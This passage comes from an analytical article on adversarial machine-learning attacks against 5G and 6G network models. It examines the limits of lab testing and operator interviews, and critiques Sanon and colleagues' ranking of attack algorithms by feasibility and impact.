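Without that access, and with little data from operators, researchers rebuild models from published papers and train them on public data. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that deployed systems will behave differently from their prototypes, because operators train on private data and may process inputs in proprietary ways. They chose public data because when researchers build their own closed network and then defeat it, others can't easily tell whether they made the target too weak.

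Radio experiments also need permission to transmit. Unauthorised interference with an operator's frequencies is illegal in many countries, including the United States. A perturbation aimed at one phone can reach others in the same cell, including some that may be making emergency calls. Researchers can't ask every customer within range for consent, and they can't always predict how far the effects of a wrong decision will spread.

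Valiakos and colleagues avoided these problems by running their conventional attack on an O-RAN base station entirely on virtual machines, which required neither expensive radio equipment nor a spectrum licence. They could also read all the traffic and break connections "without causing real disruptions". However, software passed the radio samples between machines, so the experiment left out the difficulties of a real radio path. This mattered little because the attack targeted an internal cable link, but it would matter a great deal for an attack that relies on a crafted radio signal.

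### What operators told Apruzzese and colleagues

Operators could supply some of the missing evidence, and Apruzzese and colleagues interviewed several. Their paper mentions the interviews three times. The operators confirmed that confidentiality agreements covered their 5G systems. They acknowledged that an attacker could harm them by degrading a service whose quality they had guaranteed, and that the six case studies were feasible and represented "a threat that must be taken into account".

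The three mentions of the interviews don't identify any operator or include the number of interviewees, their jobs or the questions they were asked. A network engineer who had examined the proposed attack would be a much better source than a manager who had heard a summary of it, but readers can't tell which kind the researchers spoke to or whether any interviewees disagreed.

The meaning of "feasible" is also unclear. A phone can send false reports or padded packets, so an operator could agree that the attacker's actions were possible without knowing how its own model would respond. "Feasible" can't have meant that every attack worked, because the attack on the sixth system failed in the researchers' own tests. The interviews are reasonable evidence that operators took the subject seriously in 2022, but they don't replace a test on an operator's equipment.

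The operators' concern about guaranteed quality has become more relevant since then. According to the IEEE ComSoc Techblog, Ericsson counts 106 commercial services based on network slicing at 46 providers, up from 65 services a year earlier. Almost 100 of the 390 commercial 5G operators have launched standalone 5G, which uses a 5G core network instead of 4G equipment. Apruzzese and colleagues thought automation by machine learning would be worthwhile in standalone 5G. These numbers don't show how much money an attacker could cost an operator, because not every sliced service comes with a penalty for poor performance.

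### Ranking the threats

Because there are so few tests on real equipment, operators have to rely largely on judgement to decide which attacks deserve attention. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, a paper by Sanon, Sant and Schotten for a 2025 Balkan communications conference, proposes ranking attacks by feasibility and impact. It assigns attack algorithms to four categories taken from earlier work by Edward Raff and colleagues. A "robust model" here means one trained to withstand adversarial examples.

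| Category | Criterion | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A reasonable chance of success and a measurable impact, so a robust model is essential | Fast gradient sign method, JSMA, universal perturbations, ATNs, GAP++ |
| Solvable | Practical, but existing techniques can stop it without a robust model | ZOO, UPSET and ANGRI, CG-ES |
| Unrealistic | Unlikely unless someone is negligent, so a robust model isn't worth the cost | DeepFool, DaST |
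| Impractical | Possible, but needs too much information or too many resources | L-BFGS, advGAN |

The ranking rests on the idea that risk is the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. Sanon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and faces an attack on 1% of its inputs. If every attack succeeds, the model's overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.01) = 0.9405.$$

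A robust model is therefore worthwhile only if it loses at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which would leave it at least 94.05% accurate. This assumes that it is equally accurate on altered and ordinary inputs.

This limit changes quickly with the assumptions. If attackers altered only one input in a million, the acceptable loss would shrink to about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If they altered 1% of inputs and each resulting error did twenty times as much harm as an ordinary one, a robust model with only 79% accuracy would cause the same total harm as a standard model. Sanon and colleagues recognise that some errors do more harm than others, but nobody has measured how often attackers target a mobile network's models, which is the number an operator most needs for this calculation.

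They conclude that most organisations should maximise ordinary accuracy instead of robustness, partly because a robust model can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train. That estimate may be too high for small radio models. Adversarial training of the channel predictor FIRE, for example, took only about 25 times as long as ordinary training.

A more serious problem is that the ranking is inconsistent. Its five "realistic" attacks are all white-box attacks, which Sanon and colleagues call the "least practical" kind. They rank L-BFGS as impractical partly because it requires full access to the model, but the fast gradient sign method, which they rank as realistic, requires the same access. They mark DeepFool down because it can't be used to produce a particular wrong answer, but they rank universal perturbations as realistic despite describing them as non-targeted too.

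Much of the difference arises because Sanon and colleagues favour algorithms that are fast and need little computation. Computing power is seldom the main obstacle for an attacker outside the network, who first has to learn something about the model and get the altered input to it. DaST, which they present as a way to attack without the training data, fits that situation better than most of the algorithms they call "realistic", but they rank it as unrealistic because it is complex and needs a lot of computation.

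An attack's feasibility also depends on how quickly the attacker must produce the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method needs little computation in theory, but with a large surrogate model it was too slow for Gajjar and colleagues' hostile xApp. A universal perturbation prepared in advance was fast enough. The feasibility of either method can differ between an xApp and a phone.

Sanon and colleagues call their assessment an extensive evaluation, but they report no measurements of attacks on network functions. They acknowledge that the lack of real data and deployed models makes the impact difficult to judge. Their ranking is therefore a structured opinion about 6G, and operators shouldn't use it to decide which attacks they can safely ignore in 5G.

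They recommend adversarial training and anomaly detection against realistic attacks, and the official O-RAN requirements also include adversarial training. Unlike these defenses, the O-RAN rules on database permissions can stop a hostile xApp whichever algorithm the attacker chose, but they can't stop a phone from sending false reports, because the network has to accept reports from every subscriber.
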